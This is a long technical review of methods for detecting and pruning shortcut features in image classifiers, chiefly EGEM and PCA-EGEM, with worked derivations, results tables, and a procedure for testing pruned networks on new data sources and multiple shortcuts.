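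For real classifiers, Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, propose a direct check. Within each class, they estimate the direction that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. They then triple each test image's deviation from the class average along this direction and apply the original last layer. If worst-group accuracy falls sharply, the last layer still uses the shortcut's direction. For a ResNet50 on CelebA, they found:

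| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy | Drop after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 22.8 points |
| Retraining with balanced groups | 80.6% | 2.7 points |
| DFR | 81.7% | 24.5 points |
| Scaling down weights tied to the shortcut | 81.1% | 47.8 points |

The last three networks look equally robust in an ordinary test, but only the one retrained with balanced groups stays robust when the shortcut's direction is strengthened. Scaling down weights is a form of soft pruning, so the large drop in performance after scaling suggests that soft pruning may leave networks vulnerable to a stronger shortcut. Strengthening random directions caused almost no drop.

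Tripling a signal is a severe test that may produce activations no real picture would. Across the repaired networks on CelebA, the average drop was 32.2 points when Lu and Ji tripled the signal but only 4.2 points when they amplified it by a quarter. Some of their other figures conflict with each other. On Waterbirds, DFR's worst-group accuracy after amplification was 72.1%, so it should have misclassified at most 27.9% of birds on the wrong background, but their error rates for those birds add up to 55.4%.

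Lu and Ji didn't test concept-aware pruning or autoencoder muting, though both would be good candidates. A permanent projection should do well if it removed the right direction, because there would be nothing left to amplify. Any remaining drop would come from the part of the shortcut that the projection missed.

Work on unlearning, which tries to make a network forget a whole class, suggests that pretrained features are especially persistent. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without birds, and its accuracy on birds was 0%. Restoring bird features in a middle layer raised this to 99.6%. Only a method that reset whole layers remained at 0% throughout. However, the restoration copied feature values from the original network and amplified the difference tenfold, so it shows that the later layers could still use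 these features, but not that the retrained network still produced them.

The layer at which an engineer intervenes also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove a cue from a copy of an image, then replace the original's activations at the cue's location with the copy's, one layer at a time. This undoes the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the effect has spread to other positions. A projection acts at every position, so this spread alone wouldn't make it fail, but it would fail if the signal had also spread into other directions.

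*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found no single layer responsible for shortcuts. Earlier layers mostly helped encode the shortcut, while later ones were mostly responsible for losing core features. Removing a direction from one layer may therefore leave the network able to use the shortcut through other layers. If the later layers have already discarded the core feature, a projection at the end of the network cannot recover it.

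## Pruning against shortcuts missing from the available data

Most repairs need at least some images that contain the shortcut, and someone who downloads a trained network may have none. Suppose a hospital receives a skin-lesion classifier that another group trained on the ISIC archive, and the classifier relies on the coloured patches in some of the archive's images. The hospital has a few hundred lesion photographs of its own, none with a patch. The classifier gets most of them right, and the heatmaps highlight the lesions. Filters that respond only to patches output zero on all these images, so the hospital cannot detect the reliance on patches from accuracy or heatmaps.

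Downloaded models contain such shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on the features of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative chest X-rays from one of the two data sources. PubMedCLIP treated COVID-positive scans as similar because of text printed on them. A user whose scans had no printed text could not have found this shortcut.

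*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposes explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM) for cases where the available data doesn't contain the shortcut. EGEM preserves what the network does on images the user has checked and weakens the network's response to everything else, so the user doesn't have to guess what the shortcut might be.

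### From explanations to a scaling rule

EGEM looks for new weights that minimise

average of [ ‖R_new(x) − R_old(x)‖² + Ω(x) ]

over the user's images x. R(x) is the explanation of a prediction, which lists the contributions that an attribution method assigns to the units. Ω(x) measures the network's exposure, meaning how strongly it could respond to changes in its input. The first term keeps the explanations close to those the user approved, while the second pushes all responses towards zero.

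Solving this for a whole network is impractical, so Linhardt and colleagues treat one layer at a time. They use attribution methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, in which a unit's contribution through one connection is essentially a · w · d. Here a is the unit's activation, w is the weight of the connection, and d reflects how the next unit affects the class score. They treat d as fixed while the weight changes from w to w′. This lets them solve for each connection separately, by minimising

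E[ (a w′ d − a w d)² + λ (w′ d)² ]

where E is the average over the user's images and λ sets the strength of pruning. The second term doesn't contain a, so it penalises a connection even if its unit was never active on those images. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w′ = w · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λ E[d²])

If a and d are independent, d cancels:

w′ = w · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

The fraction is the same for every connection leaving a unit, so an engineer can leave the weights unchanged and multiply the unit's output by it. With λ = 0.1, a unit with a mean square of 4 keeps 4/4.1, or 98%, of its output. A unit with a mean square of 0.01 keeps 0.01/0.11, or 9%, and a unit that was always zero keeps nothing. In a convolutional layer, one fraction applies to the whole activation map, but the derivation is then only approximate for most layers.

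Explanations do not appear in EGEM's final formula and affect the result only through the choice of images, because the user averages over images that the network classifies correctly for reasons that look right. The relevance-based pruning of Yeom and colleagues can accidentally remove a filter that responds to patches when the reference images contain no patches. EGEM uses the same effect deliberately, but scales units down instead of deleting them.

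The formula measures how active a unit is, not how much the prediction depends on it. A unit that outputs 0.1 and has an outgoing weight of 20 contributes as much as a unit that outputs 2 and has a weight of 1, but at λ = 0.1 the first keeps 9% of its output and the second keeps 98%.

### Mixed filters and principal components

Scaling filters one at a time can't separate a shortcut from a core feature in a mixed filter, because the filter is active on clean images too. Suppose filter 1 outputs l + p and filter 2 outputs l − p, where l is the lesion's signal relative to its average and p is the patch's signal. If their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the margin is 2l + p. On images without patches, both filters output l, so EGEM scales them equally, which leaves the patch as strong relative to the lesion as before.

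The extended version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same rule to the principal components of a layer's activations. If U_k is the direction of the k-th component and ā is the average activation on the clean images, then

h_k = U_k · (a − ā)

new activations = ā + Σ_k c_k h_k U_k, with c_k = E[h_k²] / (E[h_k²] + λ)

In the example, the two filters always rise and fall together on clean images, so all the variation lies along (1, 1)/√2. PCA-EGEM removes the direction (1, −1)/√2, along which the patch shifts the outputs. Both filters then output l, scaled down slightly, and the patch no longer affects the margin.

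PCA-EGEM estimates the directions to keep, so it needs only clean images, whereas Holstege and colleagues need images with the shortcut to estimate the direction to remove. But PCA-EGEM can't remove the part of a shortcut that lies along the directions it keeps. For example, if a patch raised only filter 1, by 4, it would originally change the margin by 6. PCA-EGEM would spread the rise equally over both filters, 2 each, which would reduce the effect only to 4.

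### Tests with an artefact on every image

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks, using networks trained on data where an artefact often accompanied one class. They pruned each network using up to 700 correctly classified, artefact-free images per class, then added the artefact to every test image of every class.

| Task | Artefact | Share of the affected class with the artefact in training | Result of PCA-EGEM |
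|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three pixels in a corner | 70% | Almost no drop from the artefact, but slightly lower accuracy overall |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Coloured patch | 1.5% | More than 10 points gained with the patch, though a drop remains |
| Carton or crate | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Most robust method |
| Carton or packet | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Most robust method |
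| Carton or envelope | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Less accurate than fine-tuning all layers |
| Mountain bike or tandem | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain from any method |

The digit task was too easy to separate the methods. The original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the artefact. Retraining the last layer (as in DFR, but without group labels), fine-tuning the whole network, and both versions of EGEM all brought accuracy to within 4% of the original clean accuracy.

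On ISIC, fine-tuning all layers improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on images with patches almost unchanged. This is expected, because a filter that responds only to patches outputs zero on clean images, so the gradient of its outgoing weights is zero and training does not change them. PCA-EGEM kept its clean accuracy and was the only method to gain more than 10 points on images with patches.

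Part of the remaining drop on ISIC may occur because pasted patches look unfamiliar, as Nauta and colleagues suspected in their test. For the same reason, some of the gain could reflect a general resistance to unfamiliar objects. Pasting in a shape that neither network saw in training would measure that resistance.

The carton results are less certain than the others because each of their test sets has only 100 images, plus mirrored copies. At 80% accuracy, 100 images give a standard error of 4 points. Linhardt and colleagues repeated the pruning five times, which doesn't reduce this error. They report average accuracy, which also makes a biased network look better than it is. A network that labelled every watermarked image "carton" would score 50%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

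For mountain bikes, Linhardt and colleagues suggest that pruning lost more accuracy than it protected because the frame did so little harm. A user who can't see the shortcut can't tell whether it is harmful enough to justify pruning.

Linhardt and colleagues appended the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on that set. Adding the sentence to every test review reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 50%. PCA-EGEM, which used 2,000 clean reviews, raised accuracy with the sentence to 88.8% but lowered accuracy without it by 2.3 points, to 90.1%.

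### How clean the images have to be

In the six image tasks, Linhardt and colleagues excluded the images with artefacts and treated every remaining correct prediction as approved, without anyone reviewing the explanations. For ISIC and the carton tasks, they removed the images by hand, knowing what to look for. A user who doesn't know the shortcut could approve a few images that contain it, and these may be enough to preserve it. Suppose a filter outputs 5 when a patch is present and 0 otherwise. If 1% of the images have a patch, the filter's mean square is 0.25, and at λ = 0.1 it keeps 71% of its output.

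EGEM can only reduce the sensitivity of single units, but it can increase the sensitivity of the network as a whole. This weakens another argument by Linhardt and colleagues, that EGEM is safer than retraining because it can only reduce the network's sensitivity and so can't teach it a new shortcut. In the earlier example network, unit A detects patches and has a weight of −1, which cancels the patch signal in mixed unit B. Unit A is inactive on clean images, so EGEM removes it, and the patch then adds 4 to the margin where it previously added nothing. EGEM could make a network that DFR has already repaired less robust in this way.

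### Blur, cropping and colour

The artefacts in these image tasks are objects added to the picture. To test other kinds, Linhardt and colleagues returned to the digits and replaced the corner-pixel artefact with blur, a missing lower part or a colour shift, using 50 clean images per class. Plain EGEM worked well only for the corner pixels, while PCA-EGEM reached high accuracy with all four artefacts.

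They explain this by how widely each artefact's effect spreads through a layer. If Δ is the change in the layer's activations when the artefact is added, they compute

‖Δ‖₂ / ‖Δ‖₁

which divides the square root of the summed squares by the sum of the absolute values. The ratio is 1 if only one unit changes, and 0.1 if 100 units change equally. It was highest for the corner pixels, so these were the closest to having filters of their own. This supports the case for principal components, but the network had only two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 channels. A larger network may mix features in ways that principal components don't separate.

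### Rare features are damped too

EGEM can't distinguish a shortcut from a valid feature that is missing from the user's images. Suppose a filter outputs 2 for a rare type of lesion and 0 otherwise, and one image in 400 shows that lesion. The filter's mean square is 4/400 = 0.01, so at λ = 0.1 EGEM keeps only 9% of its output. Average accuracy would barely drop, since the filter matters for only 0.25% of the images.

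Linhardt and colleagues repeated the six tasks with 25, 50, 200, 500 and 700 images per class. Small samples were often enough to improve accuracy on images with the artefact, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because the samples didn't cover all the features the network needed. A small sample also limits the number of principal components. In a fully connected layer with 512 units, 200 images span at most 199 components, so PCA-EGEM sets at least 313 to zero, regardless of what information they carry.

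More images usually helped, but not in the digit task or the carton and envelope task. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that larger samples activate more units and so lead to weaker pruning. That doesn't fit well with their observation that the networks in these two tasks were losing valid features, which weaker pruning should preserve.

Linhardt and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA photos, then pruned it using 200 images per class whose heatmaps fell mostly on the hair. The pruned network relied much less on shirt collars, which the original had treated as evidence against blond hair. It found more of the blond people among men and people with neckties or goatees, but fewer among people with hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see. The original network had probably relied on weaker cues such as make-up in those cases.

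A change in heatmaps alone would be weak evidence of this. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that training networks to produce more plausible explanations raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. As a useful second check, Linhardt and colleagues covered the lower part of each picture with an image of a wall. The original network then found more blond men and more blond people with neckties, which confirms that something in that region had been suppressing the prediction.

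### Choosing the strength without seeing the shortcut

An engineer who has images with the shortcut can try several pruning strengths and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy. An engineer who has only images without the shortcut can measure how much accuracy pruning loses on them, but not how well it protects against the shortcut.

Linhardt and colleagues reduce the choice to one number, α. If they prune L layers, the average fraction that units keep in layer l is at most

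τ_l = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1)

With five layers and α = 0.2, these limits are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so pruning is strongest near the output. This may not suit ISIC, where images with and without patches were easiest to separate in early layers.

The user then picks the smallest α for which accuracy on clean validation images falls by no more than a chosen percentage, the slack. More slack allows stronger pruning. In most tasks, a little slack reduced the harm from the artefact or kept it low, but too much lowered accuracy both with and without the artefact. The best slack varied, even between the carton tasks, which had the same watermark. On the digits, 5% slack lowered accuracy by about 4%, whereas 0% would have removed the artefact's effect without reducing accuracy. In the carton tasks, 1% slack left the networks more vulnerable to the watermark than 5% did.

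Linhardt and colleagues recommend 1% to 5% slack as a rule of thumb, with lower values for smaller samples. They could derive this range only because they had test images with the artefacts. A user has to assume that an unknown shortcut behaves like those Linhardt and colleagues tested. The mountain-bike task shows that even 5% slack may give no protection.

Small validation sets make the choice even cruder. In a two-class task with 25 images per class, setting aside a fifth of the images gives a validation set of ten. One error then lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, so a slack of either 1% or 5% allows the pruned network no additional errors. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found model selection unreliable even in an easier setting, where the validation data contained the shortcut but few images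 that broke the correlation.

### Later work

Later comparisons have mostly left EGEM out, so the evidence for the 2023 results still comes largely from the original experiments. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, Bender, Delzer and colleagues mention explanation-based pruning and argue that this family of methods has not yet fulfilled its promise. But the two methods they test from this family both target a shortcut that someone has already identified. Delzer and Bender tested the same two methods, along with DFR and two others, and also omitted EGEM.

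Bender and colleagues' own method offers another way to choose the pruning strength. A generative model alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a person judges whether the alteration changed a relevant feature. They call the share of alterations that pass this check feedback accuracy, and use it to help select a model. An engineer could compute it for several pruning strengths. However, a generator trained only on clean images is unlikely to draw a coloured patch, so it could miss the same shortcut that the user missed.

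Pruning also still damages valid features. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind EGEM, announced plans to make the pruning more precise. Linhardt and colleagues suggest replacing principal components with the subspaces from *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. In that paper, one subspace separated images with Chinese watermarks from those without, with an AUC of 0.909. But subspaces that contained shortcuts also contained other contributions, so weakening them would still do some damage. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes suppressing a bias only under certain conditions, which spares valid features in other images but requires a way to recognise when to intervene.

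Running the original and pruned networks side by side could provide such a signal. Linhardt and colleagues found that EGEM changed class scores only slightly on clean images but often much more on images with the artefact. They suggest monitoring the difference between the two networks' scores after deployment. If the hospital's two classifiers disagreed on a new photograph, a doctor could check it and might notice the patch. The photograph might instead show a rare lesion whose filter EGEM had damped, in which case the original classifier would be the one to trust.

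## Testing the pruned network beyond the training distribution

Suppose the hospital wants to know how well its pruned skin-lesion classifier will work on next year's patients. Their photographs may come from a new camera, or show an ink mark where the old ones showed a patch. Most published tests of pruning use images much closer to the training data. They also measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a filter labelled "patch" still responds to patches and little else in the new photographs. Either the accuracy gain or the filter labels can carry over without the other, so the engineer has to test both.

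### Five tests

Test images can differ from training images in several ways. For the skin classifier, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The same-source test uses held-out images from the training archive, with patches in their original proportions.
2. The rebalanced test keeps the same patches but breaks their link with the diagnosis, either by sampling equal groups or by pasting patches beside malignant lesions.
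3. The altered-shortcut test changes the colour, shape, size or position of the patch.
4. The new-source test uses photographs from another hospital or camera.
5. The other-shortcut test varies a feature that the engineer didn't set out to remove. In ISIC, Le and colleagues mention rulers, surgical marks and black borders as candidates.

A good repair can lower accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training data. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The network scored 99.2% on held-out images from the same source and 0% on its worst group. The animals alone were enough for only about 73% accuracy, so a repair that removed all four shortcuts would lower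 the same-source score by about 26 points.

Held-out images can also lack the shortcut by accident. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found no watermarks in ImageNet's validation images of cartons, although many of the training images of cartons have one. A ResNet50 classified 48% of the validation images of cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

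Most pruning studies run no test beyond the rebalanced one, and some also use rebalanced images to choose their settings. Danek and Ramaswamy chose the settings for concept-aware pruning on 150 images from each combination of class and watermark, then tested on other images from the same combinations. This is reasonable when the engineer knows the shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the settings would work for a watermark that looks different.

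The table lists the hardest test that each method reached:

| Method | Hardest test | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Removing units with high s-scores | Rebalanced | Malignant lesions with pasted patches |
| DCWP | Rebalanced | Digits whose colour no longer predicts the label |
| Concept-aware pruning | Rebalanced | Equal groups with and without watermarks |
| Muting autoencoder units | Rebalanced | 100 images from each group |
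| EGEM | Rebalanced | Artefact on every image of every class, or on none |
| Removing CLIP's text maps | Rebalanced | Trucks with an inserted logo |
| Editing a single weight | Altered shortcut | Cats and dogs beside shelves instead of the furniture seen in training |
| SpuFix | New source, in part | Photographs from outside ImageNet that show the shortcut without the object |
| PruSC | Other shortcut, in part | Portraits grouped by hair colour and age instead of hair colour and gender |

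The single-weight edit doesn't remove any filters, so its gain on the pictures with shelves is only indirect evidence about pruning. SpuFix's photographs test only whether the network predicts a class when its object is absent. PruSC's portraits come from the same collection as its training images, so they don't test the method on images from a new source.

### Changing how the shortcut looks

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built ImageNet-W, an altered-shortcut test for the carton watermark. It overlays every ImageNet validation image with a translucent watermark that repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", whereas the training watermarks name carton factories or their contact people. The new watermark cut a ResNet50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

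The networks therefore responded more to the presence of a watermark than to its wording, so pruning the filters responsible should also protect against watermarks with other wording. A repair that relies on filters cancelling one another is more vulnerable, because they may no longer cancel if the watermark is fainter or larger. Lu and Ji's amplification test raised a similar concern about soft pruning.

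An engineer could run Danek and Ramaswamy's carton classifier on ImageNet-W without collecting new photographs. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each carton image classified differently would change the class accuracy by 2 points.

Even carefully controlled benchmarks may hold constant some properties that vary in practice. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and, always on the right, a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both usually match the type of car. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that models may also learn the colours and positions that accompany a label. Moving the second object to the left would test whether a repair depends on the object's position.

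### Testing at another hospital

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examines distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, but its test design is also useful for pruned networks. The study added synthetic shortcuts that matched the label in every training image, then tested the networks on images with the shortcuts spread equally across the classes, images without the shortcuts, and images from outside the training distribution.

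On the images with shortcuts, the distilled network matched or outperformed a network trained on clean images. The clean network did much worse on these images than on clean ones, even though it could not have learned the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues found a similar drop with pasted patches. If the training data are available, a network trained without the shortcut can help to estimate how much of a pruned network's drop in performance on images with pasted patches comes from the patches' unfamiliar appearance.

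At another hospital, the camera, the patients and the way doctors assign diagnoses may all differ, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that pruning failed. Testing the original and pruned networks on the same photographs removes much of this ambiguity, because the same changes affect both.

The second hospital may also use no patches. The engineer can then use its photographs to measure how much pruning harms ordinary recognition, but not whether pruning protects against patches. That requires photographs with and without patches for each diagnosis, and the engineer may have to paste patches into some of them. If doctors at the second hospital place patches mainly beside suspicious lesions, the correlation reverses and the test becomes much harder for the original network. Correlations created by how the data was collected are probably more likely to change between hospitals than those that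 exist in the world.

A good result at one new hospital is limited evidence. The pruned network might do well there because the two archives use similar patches and cameras, so the engineer should report how the archives differ along with the accuracies.

### Comparing lists of filters

To test whether filter labels carry over, the engineer scores the same network's filters again on photographs from the second hospital and compares the two lists. Suppose each list contains the 20 highest-scoring of 512 filters. If the lists were unrelated, each filter on the second would have a 20/512 chance of being on the first, so the expected overlap is

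20 × 20 / 512 ≈ 0.8

An overlap of 5 is well above chance, since two random lists would share 5 or more filters only about 6 times in 10,000. But the other 15 of the 20 filters on the first list are missing from the second. If the second list is right for the new hospital, pruning by the first would wrongly remove those 15 filters and miss 15 others that should be pruned.

Beating chance is therefore too low a standard. A better comparison is how well the first hospital's images agree among themselves. The engineer can split them into random halves, score the filters on each half and count the overlap:

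- If the halves share only 6 filters, an overlap of 5 with the second hospital shows little extra loss. The score is probably too noisy to choose 20 filters from that many images.
- If the halves share 18 filters, most of the disagreement between hospitals comes from the change of source.

The halves and the second hospital's sample should contain the same number of images, because smaller samples produce noisier lists. The choice of score also matters, since Yeom and colleagues' relevance rankings varied much less between random samples than their Taylor rankings did.

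Longer lists overlap more by chance. For two lists of k filters, the expected overlap is k²/512, which is about 19.5 for lists of 100. An overlap of 25 would then be only slightly better than chance. To compare lists of different lengths, the engineer can calculate

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (k − expected overlap)

This measure is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the lists are identical. It is 0.22 when two lists of 20 filters share 5, and 0.07 when two lists of 100 share 25. A correlation between the full rankings is a useful addition but can't replace this measure, because it includes hundreds of filters that nobody would prune and can be high even when the rankings differ at the top.

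A fixed score threshold may not carry over to new data even when the filters behave identically. Because the s-score counts images without a patch as zero, a filter whose heatmap always falls entirely on the patch scores 0.8 if 80% of the sampled images have patches, but 0.4 if only 40% do. It exceeds Le and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 only in the first case. Computing the score only on images with patches would fix this.

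If two training runs start from different random weights, channel 37 in one network has no particular relation to channel 37 in the other, so an engineer has to match the channels before comparing the networks. One way is to run both networks on the same images, correlate every channel in one with every channel in the other, and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. The images used for matching should be separate from those used for scoring. Le and colleagues' networks all started from ImageNet weights, so many of their channels may still correspond by number, but an engineer should check this before relying on it.

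Results from retrained sparse autoencoders by Ahsan and colleagues suggest that similar accuracy across runs does not show that the runs labeled the same filters as spurious. Each run may remove different filters from a redundant set, or the gain in accuracy may come from something other than the choice of filters.

### Filter labels on unfamiliar images

A filter's label summarises its behaviour on the images used to examine it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit can behave quite differently on other inputs. They studied feature visualisations, images that an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible and that researchers often use to decide what the unit detects.

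In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit of six units to Inception-V1, an ImageNet network. One unit detected whether the input was a photograph or a generated visualisation, and its output switched the circuit between two behaviours. For example, the circuit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they used such circuits to rearrange the visualisations of the whole last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

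Their other construction is closer to the problem of pruning with limited data. They added units to one layer of a ResNet50 that were inactive on natural images but became active during visualisation. All 512 visualisations in the layer then looked nearly identical, while accuracy didn't change. An engineer who scored the added units on natural images would find no activity and might label them unused, although they strongly affect the layer's response to other inputs.

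Geirhos and colleagues designed both constructions to deceive, so the constructions show that such deception is possible but not how common it is. They also tested unaltered networks. If a visualisation shows what a cat unit detects in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They used the similarity between photographs of the same class as an upper limit. The visualisations activated largely different units from the photographs.

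This result weakens labels based mainly on generated images. It doesn't show that a patch filter will behave differently at another hospital, because a new photograph is usually much closer to the training images than a visualisation is. But an engineer can adapt the test by comparing three kinds of photograph pairs:

- two photographs with patches from the first hospital
- two photographs with patches, one from each hospital
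- one photograph from each hospital, only one of which has a patch

For each pair, the engineer measures how similarly the flagged filters respond. If the label still applies, the filters should respond almost as similarly in the second kind of pair as in the first, and more similarly than in the third. Matching the pairs by diagnosis keeps differences between lesions from distorting the comparison.

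A sparse autoencoder can also fail by reconstructing the new activations poorly. Ahsan and colleagues trained the autoencoder, selected its units and tested the repair within each dataset, so their results don't show whether the unit labels carry over to another source. An engineer could first compare the reconstruction error at the two hospitals with no units muted. If the error is much higher at the second hospital, the old unit labels are doubtful. If it is similar, the engineer can tag some of the new photographs and check whether the muted units still correlate with patches.

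### Removing one shortcut when there are several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues compare reducing reliance on shortcuts to the game Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. The UrbanCars dataset can be used to test for this because it has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. In training, each matches the car in 95% of images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

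Worst-group accuracy often doesn't show when a network has come to rely less on one shortcut but more on another, because it mainly reflects pictures in which both the background and the second object are unusual. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. In Alavi's tests on UrbanCars, a method that retrains on an earlier network's errors eliminated the drop for unusual backgrounds but increased the drop for unusual second objects to 16.4 points.

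Alavi explains how this can happen even if the network doesn't become more sensitive to the second shortcut. In his linear model, the margin is the strength of the core feature, plus the strength of each shortcut that matches the label, minus the strength of each that doesn't. A positive margin gives the correct answer. Suppose the strengths are 2 for the core feature, 3 for the background and 2.5 for a watermark:

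| Image | Original margin | Margin with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background is misleading | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the watermark is misleading | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both are misleading | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing the background causes errors on images where only the watermark is misleading. The background had been compensating for the watermark, which is no stronger than before. Worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after, but average accuracy across the four equally weighted groups falls from 75% to 50%.

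This model classifies every group correctly only if the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In Alavi's version for logistic regression, a feature that agrees with the label with probability ρ has strength log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). If each shortcut is right 95% of the time, the core feature must be right more than 95% of the time when one shortcut remains and more than 99.7% of the time when two remain.

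The effect is similar but smaller on photographs. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds and fine-tuned a ResNet50, varying either the background or the watermark independently of the label. When he varied the background, accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When he varied the watermark, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. These losses don't show up in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when he varied the background, to 85.8% when he varied the watermark, and to 98.2% when he varied both.

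The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi varied four and left the other four correlated with the label. Protection against the varied shortcuts did not carry over to the others, and accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the unvaried shortcuts were misleading.

Alavi edits training images and retrains the network, so these experiments don't test pruning directly. But deleting a shortcut's contribution removes the same term from the margin, so a pruned network should be able to lose support in the same way. Fine-tuning after pruning could also strengthen the remaining shortcuts. Inserting the other shortcut into test images before and after pruning would help the engineer distinguish these two causes. Support was lost if the insertion moves the margin by the same amount in both networks, whereas reliance has increased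 if it moves the margin further after pruning.

PruSC made the classifier more accurate on blond men but lowered its worst-group accuracy when groups were defined by hair colour and age. The pruned network may have lost another useful cue, become more reliant on age, or lost filters that help it recognise grey hair. The group accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations.

Heatmaps can be misleading here too. After Danek and Ramaswamy removed the ball from a basketball classifier, the players and court markings could have received a larger share of the relevance only because the ball no longer received any.

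Even accuracy measures can conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding the ImageNet-W watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for a ResNet50 trained on images with altered textures and by 40 points for the ordinary network. This suggests that reducing the texture shortcut made the network rely more on the watermark. But the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points for the texture-trained network, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one. The difference on cartons also represents only six of 50 images.

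Shortcuts may interact in other ways. *MiMu* suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one may make a model rely less on the strong one, but says the effects of such interactions are unknown. An engineer should therefore test important combinations as well as each shortcut alone.

### A checking procedure

1. Choose the filters, pruning strength and fine-tuning schedule before looking at the test results. Keep the test images separate from those used to score filters or choose settings.

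2. Prepare the comparison networks. These should include the original network, a network with the same fine-tuning but no pruning, and the original with a carefully refitted last layer. Repeat the comparison over several training runs and, if possible, more than one architecture. In Le and colleagues' tests on ISIC, worst-group accuracy before any repair ranged from 12% for DeiT, a vision transformer, to 42% for ResNeXt, a convolutional network. A gain on one architecture may not recur on another.

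3. Remove random filters as a baseline. Draw them from the same layers in the same numbers, and match the flagged filters for average activation and outgoing weights. Fine-tune these networks in the same way. If the flagged filters are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random sets, or a 1 in 100 chance with 99 sets.

4. Collect enough images in each group. If accuracy is about 40% and the two networks see separate images, a 10-point gain equals two standard errors with about 190 images per group. A 5-point gain needs about 770, and a 3-point gain about 2,100. Testing both networks on the same images usually reduces these numbers. The engineer should report how many predictions changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

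5. Insert the shortcut into images that lack it, and insert a neutral object at the same place as a control. Record margins as well as predictions, because redundant shortcuts can hide one another. With eight shortcuts, Alavi's test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while his test based on margins found all eight. Inspect some of the edited images to make sure that the lesion is still visible and the diagnosis still applies. This matters even more if the engineer uses them for fine-tuning. When Alavi varied only the background and 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

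6. Use the changed predictions to limit the possible error. A network that classifies an image correctly before an edit and incorrectly after it must have changed its prediction, so

   error after the edit ≤ error before the edit + share of predictions that changed

If the classifier misdiagnoses 12% of the original images and adding the patch changes 5% of its diagnoses, it misdiagnoses at most 17% of the same images with the patch. Alavi uses this reasoning to derive a guarantee that also allows for sampling error and faulty edits. On photographs of birds, the guaranteed upper limit on error was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit applies only to the edits tested, so it doesn't cover unknown shortcuts.

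7. Change the colour, size, shape and position of the shortcut one at a time, then test a few combinations. Do the same for other suspected shortcuts. Four shortcuts that are each present or absent make 16 combinations for each diagnosis, which may require too many images. In Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs, the effects of single shortcuts predicted accuracy on the combinations almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). An engineer could therefore test the shortcuts separately and use a few combinations to check whether the effects add up on the new task.

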